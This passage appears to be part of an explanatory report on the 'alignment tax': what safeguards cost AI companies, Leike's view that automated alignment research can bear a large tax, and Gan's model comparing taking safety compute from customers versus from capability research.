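| Six-week delay | 10 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Ten times the inference and revenue | 10 | 50 | 30 | 58 |

Any of the four costs can dominate. One-off work is the largest cost for a model that few people use and the smallest for a very popular one, because the other three grow with use. The table leaves out any lasting loss of customers to a competitor that releases first, which could make a delay much more expensive.

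The hardest figure to estimate is v, because a drop in benchmark scores doesn't show how many customers will leave. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since API customers can easily switch. The loss may also fall on a small group. Fable 5's classifiers made almost no difference to most software tests, but blocked much of the work a virologist would want to do.

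### Automated alignment research

Leike argues that a much larger tax is tolerable when AI systems do alignment research, because they aren't competing for customers. If each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of this research, and the research would take 1% of the new system's development cost without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. He thinks a performance tax of 10x or even 100x could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

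However, he says the costs compound if the tax on each generation is much higher than on the one before. If researchers need to find only one solution that works for all future systems, he thinks the tax doesn't matter much unless it pushes the total cost above what humanity can raise in time. Delay matters in both cases, because if alignment research falls behind, people would have to slow AI development, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate.

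The argument depends on the research using a small share of compute. Gan cites an Anthropic estimate, based on one week in 2026, that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute. If all of that work needed ten times the compute, it would use 60%, and the company would have to do much less of something else. The argument also assumes that extra compute can make up for the lost performance, which isn't true if a safeguard blocks the research itself.

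### Customers or capability research

If a company needs more compute for safety research, it can cut back on serving customers or slow its work on more capable models. Gan, an economist, compares these options in a calibrated model. The results follow from the model's assumptions and aren't measurements of any company's costs.

The imagined company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe during that period, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator tries to minimize this probability while keeping customers' losses to at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months.

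Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and its compute becomes available to customers. The delay is less than proportional because research speed in the model depends on the square root of compute. Halving the research share would slow progress at any given moment to 71% of what it would otherwise be, but would add only 4.1 months in total because the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

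Slower capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. At the allocation Gan examines, taking compute from capability research therefore reduces the accumulated risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. This extra reduction is worth the delay if customers could use less than 63.5% of the compute once the research is finished. Above that share, it is better to take the compute from customers.

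If customers bear the loss, the safety share rises to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company also does most of the extra safety work early, the probability falls to 51%. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the probability starts at 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

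Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from serving customers is sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, taking it from research loses less value, however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%. The threshold also changes greatly with the value placed on serving customers. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the service provided. If it grows with the fourth root instead, taking compute from capability research always loses less value.

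The model covers a single company and represents competitors only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay. It measures lost service on an index rather than in revenue, so it can't give the alignment tax in dollars. Testing its predictions would require records of how much compute goes to research, goes to customers, and sits idle, and of how much particular safety work reduces risk. Anthropic plans its compute as one shared pool, and its 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels from staff.
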